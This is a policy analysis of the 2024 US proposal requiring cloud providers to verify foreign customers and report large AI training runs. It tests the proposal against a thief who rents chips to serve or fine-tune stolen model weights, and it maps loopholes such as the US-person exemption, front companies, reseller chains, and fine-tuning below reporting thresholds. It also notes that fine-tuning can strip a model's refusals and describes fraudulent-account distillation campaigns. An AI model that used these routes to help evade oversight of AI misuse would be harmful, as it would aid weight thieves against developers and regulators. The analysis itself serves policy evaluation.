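# Cloud Know-Your-Customer Rules for AI Training and the Use of Stolen Model Weights

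## The 2024 proposal and the problem of stolen weights

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules for cloud computing legally require companies that rent out computers to find out who is renting them. Banks have long had similar duties, mainly to prevent money laundering and the financing of terrorism. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to tell the government when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large artificial intelligence (AI) model. As far as the public record shows, Commerce never made the proposal final.

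The reporting half of the proposal covers training, the long and expensive process that produces a model. Someone who has stolen a finished model does not need to repeat that process. They need only enough computing power to run or adapt the model, which they can rent by the hour from the same cloud providers. Whether customer screening would catch them depends on how models work and on exactly what the government asked providers to look for.

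### What a thief has and what a thief still needs

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them with what the user types. The proposed rule, reproduced in AGORA's public database of AI laws as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, defines a weight as a "numerical parameter within an AI model that helps determine the model's outputs".

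If *w* stands for all the weights and *x* for an input, the model computes an output *f*(*w*, *x*). Training searches for a good *w*, starting from random numbers. The computer gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next fragment with the actual one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Each step replaces *w* with *w* − *η*∇*L*(*w*), where *L* measures the error, ∇*L* is its slope with respect to each weight, and *η* sets the size of the step. A developer of a leading model repeats this over trillions of fragments, on thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months.

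Running the finished model is called inference, or "serving" when it is done for users or software agents. During inference, *w* stays fixed and the computer only calculates *f*(*w*, *x*) for each new input. Fine-tuning uses the same kind of step as training but starts from a finished *w*, and a modest amount of new data is often enough to teach the model a skill or change how it responds. The proposed rule counts as training "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". This wording covers fine-tuning but not inference, which is missing from the rule's long list of definitions.

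A thief who copies the weights gets *w*, the result of the whole search, without having to gather the training data, repeat the failed experiments that preceded the successful run, or pay for that run. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. The thief also needs software that matches the model's design, which may mean stealing more files or reconstructing some code.

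A company that sells access to its model over the internet keeps the weights on its own servers, where it can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Someone with a private copy of the weights avoids these controls. Fine-tuning can also weaken the model's trained tendency to refuse requests, so a thief's two most likely uses, serving the model and fine-tuning it, often go together.

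A thief who has the weights still needs hardware to run them. Large models run on accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's H100 that are built for the arithmetic of training and inference. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 800-gigabyte model in the example has to be spread over a group of linked chips unless the thief first compresses it. Such machines are expensive, and US export controls prevent some buyers from getting the best ones. Renting avoids the purchase price and, at least until recently, has often been a way around the export controls too.

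The proposed rule covers infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the provider supplies processing, storage and networks and the customer installs software of their own choosing. It defines IaaS broadly, including shared machines and whole physical servers, services the provider helps manage and those it does not, and even free trials. IaaS is useful to a thief because a customer can upload 800 gigabytes of model weights from anywhere and run them, whereas a customer of a hosted chatbot can use only the model the company offers.

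### How a rule about hackers came to cover AI

The proposal originated in Executive Order 13984, which was about foreign hackers renting American servers, not about AI. President Trump signed it on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. O'Brien (2021), in *Statement from National Security Advisor Robert C. O'Brien*, described the order as closing a "longstanding, critical, security loophole" in American IaaS products.

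The clearest account of the loophole is in the preamble to the later proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Foreign attackers had used rented American servers to steal intellectual property and sensitive data, to spy, and to target critical infrastructure. They were hard to follow because they could move quickly to other rented servers after an operation. Some went through foreign resellers, which buy capacity from American providers and rent it to others. A reseller might keep no record of its customers, leaving investigators nothing to collect even with a court order. Theft was thus among the government's concerns from the start, but the concern was theft carried out from rented servers. A thief who steals model weights may rent a server only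 afterwards, to use them.

Order 13984 gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to propose rules requiring providers to verify the identity of any foreign person who obtains an account (Federal Register, 2021). It also provided for "special measures" that would let the Secretary restrict or forbid accounts for particular foreign persons, or for persons in particular foreign jurisdictions, linked to malicious cyber activity. The order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat regulate certain dealings with foreigners. President Obama had declared such an emergency over cyberattacks in 2015. This legal basis helps explain why the proposal covers only foreign customers.

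Commerce missed the July 2021 deadline by two and a half years. That September, it published *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which invites comments before a rule is drafted. According to the Bureau's summary of the 21 comments it received, providers had no common practice for checking customers. They normally asked for an email address and a means of payment, but other requirements varied. Commenters generally supported verifying customers' identities, though most expected the rules to be a burden. Some thought identity checks would be futile because capable attackers would know how to get past them. Others warned that foreign customers would switch to providers based outside the United States. Both objections are stronger when the customer is a well-funded thief of AI models.

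The dates suggest that officials added the AI provisions to a nearly finished rule about hackers during the White House's five-month review. Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows federal security rules, recorded that the draft proposal went to the White House on 16 August 2023. The government's description of the draft that autumn mentioned only Order 13984. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI. The White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023) reported it to Congress as a further step in the same cyber emergency. Section 4.2 of the order told Commerce to also propose that providers report foreign persons who rent computing to train large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks, and that providers make their foreign resellers verify customers too. White House reviewers cleared the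 proposal on 19 January 2024, and Commerce published it ten days later.

The 2024 proposal has two parts. The first would require every US provider of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to keep a written Customer Identification Program (CIP), a set of procedures for establishing whether a customer is foreign and, if so, who the customer really is. This duty arises when somebody asks to open an account, whatever they plan to do with it, so it covers a foreigner renting one small server for a website as well as one renting a thousand accelerators. The second part would require a provider to report to Commerce when it learns of a transaction that could allow a foreign person to train a large model with dangerous cyber capabilities. A foreign customer who only runs a finished model clearly falls under the first part, but how far the second could apply to that customer depends on the exact wording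 of the reporting duty.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), compared the proposed identity checks with KYC duties in other industries, which help firms spot fraud, theft and the facilitation of terrorism. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade association of internet infrastructure companies, wrote in April 2024 that the proposal had "fatal flaws" and would probably harm companies, the privacy of internet users and ultimately national security.

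### Where the proposal stands

For a time Commerce seemed set to go ahead with the proposal. Federal agencies publish an agenda of the rules they are working on about twice a year. The autumn 2024 agenda listed the proposal, under the identifying number RIN 0694-AJ35, at the "final rule stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024). The next step would have been a binding rule.

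President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, and the proposal is missing from three later documents on the government's regulatory plans. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), which covers the spring 2025 agenda, does not include it among the proposed, final or completed rules. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket* is a law firm's selection of rules from the following agenda, which looks ahead to October 2026, and it does not list the proposal as pending, long-term, completed or withdrawn. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* also omits it from the three priorities for BIS, which were a new framework for AI exports, tariffs on copper products, and looser controls on drones.

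None of this is a formal withdrawal. Both published lists are partial, and the spring 2025 list leaves out long-term actions, the category where agencies tend to put rules they don't plan to finish soon. Most likely, Commerce has shelved the proposal without announcing a decision to abandon it.

Two other entries in the agendas are easy to mistake for the 2024 proposal. One, on reporting requirements for developing advanced AI models and computing clusters, was still at the final stage in spring 2025, but it targets those who build models and own large clusters. The other, on "cloud computing products and services", belongs to a Commerce programme that guards against technology supplied by companies controlled by foreign adversaries. It concerns foreign sellers of cloud services, whereas the 2024 proposal concerns foreign buyers.

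Order 13984, the older of the two orders behind the proposal, appears to be still in place. When the President extended the cyber emergency for another year, in a notice of 24 March 2026 in the Federal Register (2026), he listed Order 13984 among the steps taken under it. The notice records the revocation of Order 14110 but not of Order 13984. Commerce could therefore still finish the identity-check part of the proposal under Order 13984, which President Trump signed. The revoked order called for the reports on AI training and contained the explicit instruction to bind foreign resellers, so reviving either would probably take a new order or some other legal basis. Commerce has meanwhile turned to export controls, with a rule on remote access to advanced chips that the Bureau of Industry and Security published on 19 November 2026.

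### The case to be tested

The best-known cases of model weights getting out were leaks. In early 2023, somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024, an employee at a customer of the French company Mistral leaked a compressed copy of a Mistral model. By the end of 2024, no leading developer had publicly confirmed that an intruder had copied a frontier model's weights, though an undetected theft would not have become public, and there may have been cases in the two years since.

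Stolen weights are harder for a cloud provider to detect when the developer has not noticed the theft. A bank can check a payment against a list of stolen cards because cardholders have reported them, but a developer cannot report a theft it has not discovered, and the weights look like any other large file on the provider's machines.

Suppose a person or organisation has a working copy of the weights of someone else's model, possibly without the owner's knowledge. The holder has too few accelerators and goes to a cloud provider for more, directly or through a reseller. (Rules of this kind cannot help against a thief who has enough chips of their own, because there is no provider to screen them.) The holder wants to serve the model, fine-tune it, or both, and does not intend to repeat the original training run. If the provider faithfully carried out every duty in the proposal, would it learn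 who this customer was, recognise what the machines were doing, have to report it, and have grounds to stop it?

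## Checking who the customer is

The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposal would require identity checks when a customer opens an account, so the checks would cover even a customer who rents computing power only to run a stolen model. How effective they would be against that customer depends on how much the provider learns from them and how hard it is for someone with money and patience to mislead the provider.

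### What the provider has to find out

A provider first determines whether the customer and its beneficial owners are US persons. Under the proposal, a beneficial owner is an individual who owns or controls at least 25 percent of the customer or exercises "substantial control" over it. If the customer and every beneficial owner are US persons, the rule doesn't apply to the account. For example, if an American owns 80 percent of a Delaware company and a foreigner owns 20 percent, the account counts as American unless the foreigner exercises substantial control in some other way. If the foreigner owned 30 percent, he would be a beneficial owner and the provider would have to verify his identity.

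The provider collects a foreign customer's full legal name (for a business, every name it has traded under), street address, email address, telephone number, and the place from which the customer will use the service. It also collects the means and source of payment, which may be a card, a bank account or a cryptocurrency wallet. A company also gives the country under whose law it exists and the names of its beneficial owners. After the account opens, the provider continues to log the internet protocol (IP) addresses from which anyone uses or administers it, with dates and times.

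The preamble and the draft text differ on how much of this information Americans would have to supply. Under the preamble, providers would collect the minimum data from every prospective customer, but the list in section 7.302 covers only foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. According to the law firm Akin's summary, *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), providers would have to identify beneficial owners on American accounts as well. In practice, a provider would have to ask every customer for some information, since it cannot otherwise tell who is foreign, and the draft calls for "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claims to be a US person.

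The provider must then verify the customer's identity, using documents, other methods, or both. It decides which documents to accept and how to check that they are genuine. It must reach a "reasonable belief" that it knows the customer's true identity, which is well short of certainty. If the ordinary methods fail for a company, or leave the provider in doubt, the provider must ask for more information about the individuals behind the company, including those who sign on its behalf. The draft prescribes no particular method, though the Bureau asked commenters whether it should point providers to the federal government's technical guidelines on digital identity. The Bureau estimated that identifying a customer, verifying the answers and filing the record would take one employee twenty minutes on average.

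For customers whose identity the provider cannot verify, the CIP must set out when the provider refuses an account, when it closes one, and on what terms the customer may use an account in the meantime, for example with restricted permissions or closer monitoring. This is not quite consistent with the draft's requirement that providers verify identity before they open an account, and the Bureau asked for comments on whether to allow earlier access at all. The Bureau evidently expected some unverified customers to have accounts, because the form that providers send to Commerce has an entry for the number of accounts held by foreign customers whose identity they have not verified, with the date each account began. Section 7.302 sets no limit on how long a customer may use an account before being verified, which could help a thief who wants only a few weeks of computing.

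After that, the customer has to tell the provider about any new beneficial owner, and the provider has to recheck its information from time to time.

### Customers who come through a reseller

Foreign resellers would have to follow the same procedure. Under section 7.303, an American provider must make sure that each of its foreign resellers keeps a written CIP, and must give that document to Commerce within ten calendar days of a request. If the provider receives evidence that a reseller is not carrying out its CIP, or is making no good-faith effort to prevent malicious cyber activity, it must take steps to close the reseller's account. Once it knows that the reseller has not fixed the problem, it must end the relationship within 30 days. American resellers count as providers themselves, though they may use the CIP of the company whose capacity they sell.

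This would close much of the reseller loophole that worried officials in 2021, but the American provider would still know the final customer only through the reseller. It would have a description of the reseller's checks, and would have to act only once it received evidence of a failure. Section 7.303 does not require it to test a sample of the reseller's customers itself.

Longer chains are less certain. The preamble describes a foreign reseller as a foreign person with an account "with a U.S. IaaS provider". On that wording, a company that rents from a reseller and rents the capacity out again would go through a check as a customer but would have no clear duty to check customers of its own. The definition in the draft text leaves out those words, so Commerce could have read it to cover the whole chain. (Foreign companies that rent out chips they own themselves are beyond the proposal's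 reach.)

### Who would pass

The widest gap is the exemption for US persons, a term that includes citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under American law, and anyone located in the United States, whatever their nationality. The proposal therefore does not cover a thief who lives there. Nor does it cover a foreign thief who works through an American account holder, unless the provider's checks reveal that someone foreign is behind the account. Cloud providers also cannot look up a company's owners in a central register. The US Treasury's federal register was never open to the general public, and in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to it.

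The definition of "beneficial owner" fits state-owned customers badly because a beneficial owner must be an individual, not a ministry or state investment fund. If no individual holds 25 percent, the provider must ask who has "substantial control." The Bureau did not define that term and asked for comments on it. The same problem arises when a company's shares are spread among many holders.

The Bureau also chose not to make providers collect and verify national identification numbers. After the public comments of 2021, it judged that this would be unduly burdensome and that providers could verify identity without it. The rule for American banks, which has the same name and the same "reasonable belief" standard, requires a taxpayer number for an American and usually the number of a passport or similar document for a foreigner. The difference matters because many people can share a name and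 an address, while an identification number belongs to one person and one issuing authority. Under the proposal, a cloud provider could still ask for a passport but would not have to.

Akin explains that Commerce could also exempt a provider from the CIP entirely if it follows security best practices and runs the draft's "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program". The provider would have to show that it can detect and respond to warning signs, oversee its resellers and help law enforcement with forensic information. This exchange may make sense for ordinary hacking, because an attack launched from a rented server produces traffic that a provider can notice and victims who complain. A customer who runs a model on rented chips may produce neither, so the exemption could remove the identity record and provide little in return.

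Finally, a customer using stolen weights may not need to lie about who they are. Suppose a foreign software company with a real office, real owners and an ordinary bank account has bought weights from an intruder, and the developer has not noticed the theft. The company rents accelerators in its own name and answers every question truthfully, so the provider forms a reasonable belief about who it is. An identity check can stop such a customer only if somebody already has a reason to distrust the name.

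### Fraudulent accounts by the thousand

No public case shows a thief of model weights going through a cloud provider's identity checks. The nearest evidence concerns customers who wanted the outputs of a model they had no permission to use. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying the abilities of its Claude models by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic did not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so the three companies would have needed accounts that hid their identity.

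Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts used by MiniMax, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of roughly 670 each. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. Much of the access came through commercial proxy services, which resold it through large networks of accounts. One network ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

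These are one company's accusations against competitors, and none of the three had publicly answered them when TechInformed reported the story. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint to a US House committee, saying that employees of one of the three, DeepSeek, had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

The case is better evidence about ordinary commercial sign-up than about the 2024 proposal, because no law made Anthropic run a CIP. Anthropic has since tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that the fraudsters had used most. A check of documents and beneficial owners would probably have kept out many of the 24,000 accounts. The case also shows that a well-funded organisation can pay specialist intermediaries to get past account controls, and that there is enough demand for this service to support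 a business.

A renter with stolen weights would have an easier task than the distillers in one respect. Distillation can be split into millions of short exchanges, and the companies needed thousands of accounts partly because heavy use of any single one would have stood out. Running a copy of a model takes a group of linked accelerators, which one account can supply. A thief could therefore put all their effort into one convincing identity rather than spread it across many disposable ones.

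Anthropic did eventually trace the campaigns, partly with the kinds of information that a CIP collects. It compared IP addresses and examined the technical data attached to requests, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and synchronized their traffic. The request data from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

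### Megaspeed and the question of who owns a company

Fake accounts are a problem because of their number, but a single registered company with a large budget and obscure owners poses a different problem. The best recent example is Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips and installed them in data centres in South-East Asia. Because it bought the chips rather than renting them, the 2024 proposal would not have applied to its purchases. But the central question about Megaspeed has been who its beneficial owners are, which a cloud provider with a CIP would ask about any foreign company.

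Megaspeed's age depends on whether one counts from its incorporation or from its split from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) dates its incorporation to 2015, under the name 7Road International. World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a digest of a New York Times investigation from October 2025, dates its creation to 2023, when it split from 7Road. Megaspeed soon bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips, most of them through the American subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company under US sanctions for helping China's military.

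Several facts might have made a seller hesitate. Thairath Online reported that Megaspeed imported Nvidia equipment worth many thousands of times its cash on hand without explaining where the money came from. According to Tom's Hardware, American officials noticed that the volume of chips did not match the capacity of the data centres Megaspeed had disclosed. In November 2026 a reporter for The Straits Times found an interior design firm at the registered address of Megaspeed's parent company, Swiftdata (Liang, 2026, *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*). Many lawful companies register at addresses where they do no work, so this alone proves little. Two weeks later, *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) used corporate records to trace a web of companies connecting Megaspeed to past investment by the Chinese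 state. Aaron Bartnick, who had worked on technology security in the Biden administration, told The New York Times, in *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, that Megaspeed's ownership claims were among "many red flags" that should have made Nvidia's executives think twice.

The US Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents and Singaporean police carried out an inspection and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive. In October Senator Cotton's office sent a letter urging Commerce to look into Megaspeed's "suspicious ownership", which American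 officials were already examining.

Commerce did not add Megaspeed and six other firms to the Entity List, its register of foreign parties that need a licence to receive American technology, until 23 November 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). Commerce cited a "significant risk" that the firms were or would become involved in diverting chips, but Bot Mutiny points out that it did not claim to have proved any diversion. No criminal charges had been reported by then. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing throughout, and told CNA that it had hired an American law firm to make a "comprehensive census" of its chips (*Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026). The ownership question was still open, and *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), a report on ChinaTechNews.com,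 described more than a year of government inquiry into it.

If investigators with the power to demand records cannot quickly establish who controls a company, a clerk at a cloud provider will not do so from a form. But under section 7.302, the provider's procedures apply as soon as it cannot form a reasonable belief about a beneficial owner, and it may then refuse the account without proving anything. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed because of doubts alone, almost a year and a half before Commerce acted, but this was after an official inquiry and after Megaspeed had bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. A provider that looks for reasons to doubt a large customer risks losing revenue, and the draft lets the provider decide how thoroughly to check.

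### What banking has learned

Banks and company-formation firms have worked under similar rules for decades, and researchers have tested how well the formation firms comply. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2012) posed as consultants who wanted to form a company without drawing attention to its owners. They sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 formation firms in 182 countries. International standards required the firms to identify the real customer. In 48 percent of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent it did not ask for any identity documents.

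Some of the variations they tried are directly relevant to the cloud proposal. Reminding firms of the international standards did not make them more likely to comply, even when the email mentioned penalties. Offering to pay extra for confidentiality made them less likely to ask for documents. Firms in well-known tax havens complied more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. This suggests that enforcement matters more than a rule's wording, since the havens had faced years of outside pressure to reform. It also matters for the exemption for American customers, because an American company is among the easier kinds to obtain without revealing who owns it.

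The failure rate does not apply directly to cloud providers. The researchers wrote to company-formation firms, many of them very small, and asked only for a first response, without completing the purchases. A large cloud provider has a compliance department and far more to lose. But the provider will often be checking documents that such a firm produced. If the firm never learned who its client was, the owner's name may be false even though the certificate of incorporation is genuine.

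Court records support the same conclusion. *The Puppet Masters* (2011), a World Bank and United Nations study by van der Does de Willebois and colleagues, reviewed 213 large corruption cases and found that 150 involved at least one company or similar legal structure that hid, at least in part, who owned the money. The study covers only detected cases, so it cannot show how often a bank's checks fail. It does show that people with large sums to hide routinely use companies, and that many managed to move the money.

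### What the checks would still achieve

Identity checks could be useful even if they would not stop an intelligence service, because the people who obtain stolen weights will differ greatly in means. After a leak, anyone can download the files, and most of those who do will have no front company, American accomplice or experience forging documents. A student or small criminal group that now needs only an email address and a working payment card would have to produce an identity that survives some scrutiny. Many would give up or make do with whatever hardware they could buy.

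For a better-funded thief, the added expense is probably small compared with the rent for the accelerators. A stricter check would have raised costs for Anthropic's adversaries each time they replaced an account, which they had to do continually, but a thief with one good front company pays only once. The size of the order may help the provider more than the form does. Cloud companies commonly limit how many accelerators a new account can start until staff approve more, and a customer who asks for a large group will usually deal with a salesperson. The provider could then compare the request with what the company appears to be, as a seller might have compared Megaspeed's orders with its cash.

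Keeping customer records may prove more useful than turning customers away. The Bureau listed law enforcement's need for such records among the proposal's purposes, and providers would keep them for two years after an account closes or falls out of use. A developer may learn of a theft only months after it happened. If investigators then obtain the thief's IP address or payment details, they could ask providers which accounts match, even if the thief used a false name. Providers would not have these records for an account that passed as wholly American, so investigators would have only what the provider keeps for its own billing and security.

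## Which AI workloads the proposal would have reported

A foreign company that has bought stolen weights and rents accelerators under its own name would probably pass the identity checks. The other half of the 2024 proposal concerns what customers do with the machines. Section 7.308 would require providers to report certain foreign customers to Commerce. Whether those would include someone using stolen weights depends on what counts as "training" and as a "large" model.

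### The duty to report

The proposal would have required a provider to file a report whenever it had "knowledge" of a covered transaction. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's definition, a transaction was covered if a foreign person made it, or someone else made it for them, and if it "results or could result" in somebody training a large model whose abilities might help with malicious cyber activity. Any transfer of value would have counted as a transaction, even if it had only been proposed, so the duty could arise before the customer started any machines. It could also arise later, if the customer's plans changed so that a rental that would not have produced such a model now could.

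Running an approved abuse-prevention programme could exempt providers from the identity checks, but not from this reporting duty. Foreign resellers would report to the American provider, which would pass the reports on. But a foreign subsidiary of an American cloud company does not count as a US provider, so a customer who signed with the subsidiary might be outside the rule.

The Bureau gave four examples. In one, a foreign corporation signs an agreement to train a large model on an American provider's machines. In another, an American company invests in a foreign one, pays partly in computing credits, and has reason to believe the foreign company will use them to train a large model. In the other two, an American company agrees to train a model for a foreign client. One of these companies learns partway through that the model will be more capable than planned. The other keeps its machines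 in someone else's data centre but still has to file the report itself. All four examples involve a plan to train a new model, and none covers a customer who arrives with a finished one.

According to the blog NYU Compliance & Enforcement, the Bureau took its definition of knowledge from the export regulations, which have used it since 1996. A person has knowledge of a fact if they are certain of it or are aware of a high probability that it exists or will occur. Officials can infer this awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of facts. A provider therefore has knowledge if it ignores a customer's email about plans to train a huge model, but probably not if it has never had a reason to ask.

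This standard is hard to reconcile with the words "could result", because almost any rental of accelerators could lead to training. SIIA (2024), a trade association whose members include cloud providers, complained that providers would have to investigate virtually every customer who bought computing capacity. It asked Commerce to limit the duty to transactions that actually result in the training of a large model. At its widest, the phrase would cover even a thief who only runs a stolen model, since the same chips could also train one. The Bureau can hardly have intended this, because its estimate of the government's costs assumed that officials would review 500 notifications, far fewer than the number of foreign customers who rent accelerators.

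### When a model counts as large

Under section 7.301, a large model is one that has the "technical conditions of a dual-use foundation model" or other "technical parameters of concern", and has capabilities that could aid or automate malicious cyber activity. The Bureau's examples of such activity include discovering software vulnerabilities, choosing targets and spreading disinformation. A dual-use foundation model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and is useful in many contexts. It also performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. A model can qualify even if its developer's safeguards make it refuse dangerous requests.

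The definition does not specify an amount of computing. BSA, which represents software companies, called the phrase "technical parameters of concern" imprecise (BSA, 2024). Commerce received 522 submissions on the proposal, and some offered other definitions of a large model (Akin, *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, 2024). The Bureau intended to set the technical conditions later, in interpretive rules that it would update as the technology advanced. Commerce never completed the proposal, so it never needed to issue those rules.

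Order 14110 contained an interim test for use until Commerce set its own. Under section 4.2(c), as printed in the Federal Register (2023), a model had to meet two conditions:

- It required more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations.
- Its training took place on a cluster of machines in a single data centre, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second.

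At that maximum speed, a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Since a model had to meet both conditions, a developer who split the work among several smaller data centres might have trained a very large model that did not qualify. The interim test lapsed when President Trump revoked the order. If Commerce revived the draft today, providers would have no numerical threshold until the department set one.

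The definition also leaves out dangers unrelated to computers. *Comment on the Commerce Department's Proposed Cloud Computing Rules* (2024), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, suggested adding reports on foreign customers whose cloud purchases were likely to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons easier for non-experts to obtain. The order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but only for the reports that developers themselves had to make. The cloud proposal would not cover a stolen biology model with no use in hacking, however dangerous it was.

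A provider that knew the exact size of a customer's file of stolen weights still could not tell whether the model met the legal definition of a large model, because the 10²⁶ threshold applies to the number of operations used in training. By a common approximation, a model that uses all of its *N* weights on every fragment of text takes about 6*ND* operations to train on *D* fragments. For each fragment, roughly two operations per weight go into computing the prediction and four into working out how to adjust the weights. The earlier example model, with 400 billion weights, would take 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train on 15 trillion fragments, which is below the threshold, and 1.08 × 10²⁶ to train on 45 trillion, which is just above it. Its weights would occupy 800 gigabytes in either case.

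### What a report would contain

The provider would give Commerce much the same identifying details as it collects for the identity checks. It would also report the training run's estimated number of operations, its expected start and finish dates, and the customer's training practices, including what is probably the type of accelerator (the wording is garbled). Finally, it would describe how the customer protects trained weights and list any incident in the past four years in which someone gained unauthorised access to the customer's weights or source code.

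Commerce thus wanted to know whether a customer had been the victim of a theft, but the proposal would not require reports to include where the customer's own weights came from. A company that fine-tuned a stolen model could truthfully describe a small run, good security and no incidents. Section 7.308(e) would let the Bureau request more information about activities that raised national security concerns. An official could then ask which model the company had started from, but the original report would give the official little reason to ask.

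Providers said they would often be unable to complete the report themselves. In CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), a group of trade associations told Commerce that providers do not readily have information about their customers' training or cybersecurity practices. Providers would have to ask the customer and pass on the answers.

### Five uses of stolen weights

The table shows when the provider would have to file a report if the stolen model met both conditions of the order's interim test, the thief were foreign, and the provider somehow knew all the relevant facts. It leaves aside the widest reading of "could result". For fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the answer depends on whether the developer's original training counts towards the threshold along with the run on the rented machines.

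| Use of the stolen weights | Is it training? | Report if the original training counts? | Report if only the rented run counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing them | No | No | No |
| Serving the model | No | No | No |
| Fine-tuning it | Yes | Yes | No, the run is far too small |
| Training a smaller model on its outputs | Yes, of the smaller model | No, unless the smaller model is itself large | No, unless that run passes 10²⁶ |
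| Further reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Only if that run passes 10²⁶ |

**Storing.** A foreign customer who only keeps the weights on a provider's disks still goes through the identity checks, but storing weights does not train a model.

Serving a model leaves its weights unchanged, so it falls outside the draft's definition of training. "In-context learning", in which a model picks up a task from examples in the user's message, lasts only while the model has access to that message, and few people would call it training. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), at one point describes the duty as covering transactions "involving access to dual-use foundation models", which would include serving. Elsewhere it describes the duty as covering training, and section 7.308 supports only that description. A thief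 could therefore serve a stolen model to thousands of users without giving the provider anything to report.

**Fine-tuning** is the hardest use to classify. It clearly meets the draft's definition of training, but it is less clear whether someone who fine-tunes a large model is training a large model, as section 7.308 requires. SIIA pointed out that the definition of training does not separate pre-training, the long initial phase, from the post-training that follows it, and asked Commerce to exclude fine-tuning because the rule's scope would otherwise become "enormous".

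The argument for requiring a report is that "large" describes the model, not the training run. On this reading, a customer who fine-tunes a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to produce is training a large model, however short the new run is. The preamble supports this argument, because the Bureau wrote there that the technical conditions might include "the compute used to pre-train the model", and pre-training ends before fine-tuning starts.

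The opposing argument is that the order and the draft were about people who produce large models. Order 14110 called for a report when a foreign person rents computing "to train a large AI model", and it referred to this activity as a "training run". In ordinary speech, adjusting a finished model is not training a large model. The content of the report also fits this reading because it includes the operations used in the run itself. BSA wanted Commerce to adopt a similar approach explicitly, by requiring reports only on foreign customers who had access to a defined amount of training compute, such as 10²⁶ operations.

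Whether fine-tuning would have been reported depends on which of these readings applies, because fine-tuning takes so little computing. Fine-tuning the 400-billion-weight model on 100 million fragments takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10⁸ = 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations, about 1/400,000 of the threshold.

The wording slightly favours counting the original training. But providers would then have to report to Commerce whenever a foreign company adapted a sufficiently large model for translation or customer service, even if the developer had published the weights. Combined with the phrase "could result", this reading would cover most foreign customers with enough memory to load such a model. Commerce therefore had good practical reasons to write its later notices so that only large runs counted, and the industry was pressing it to narrow the rule. Without such a notice, a provider that failed to report a fine-tuning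 customer could argue that the rule was unclear.

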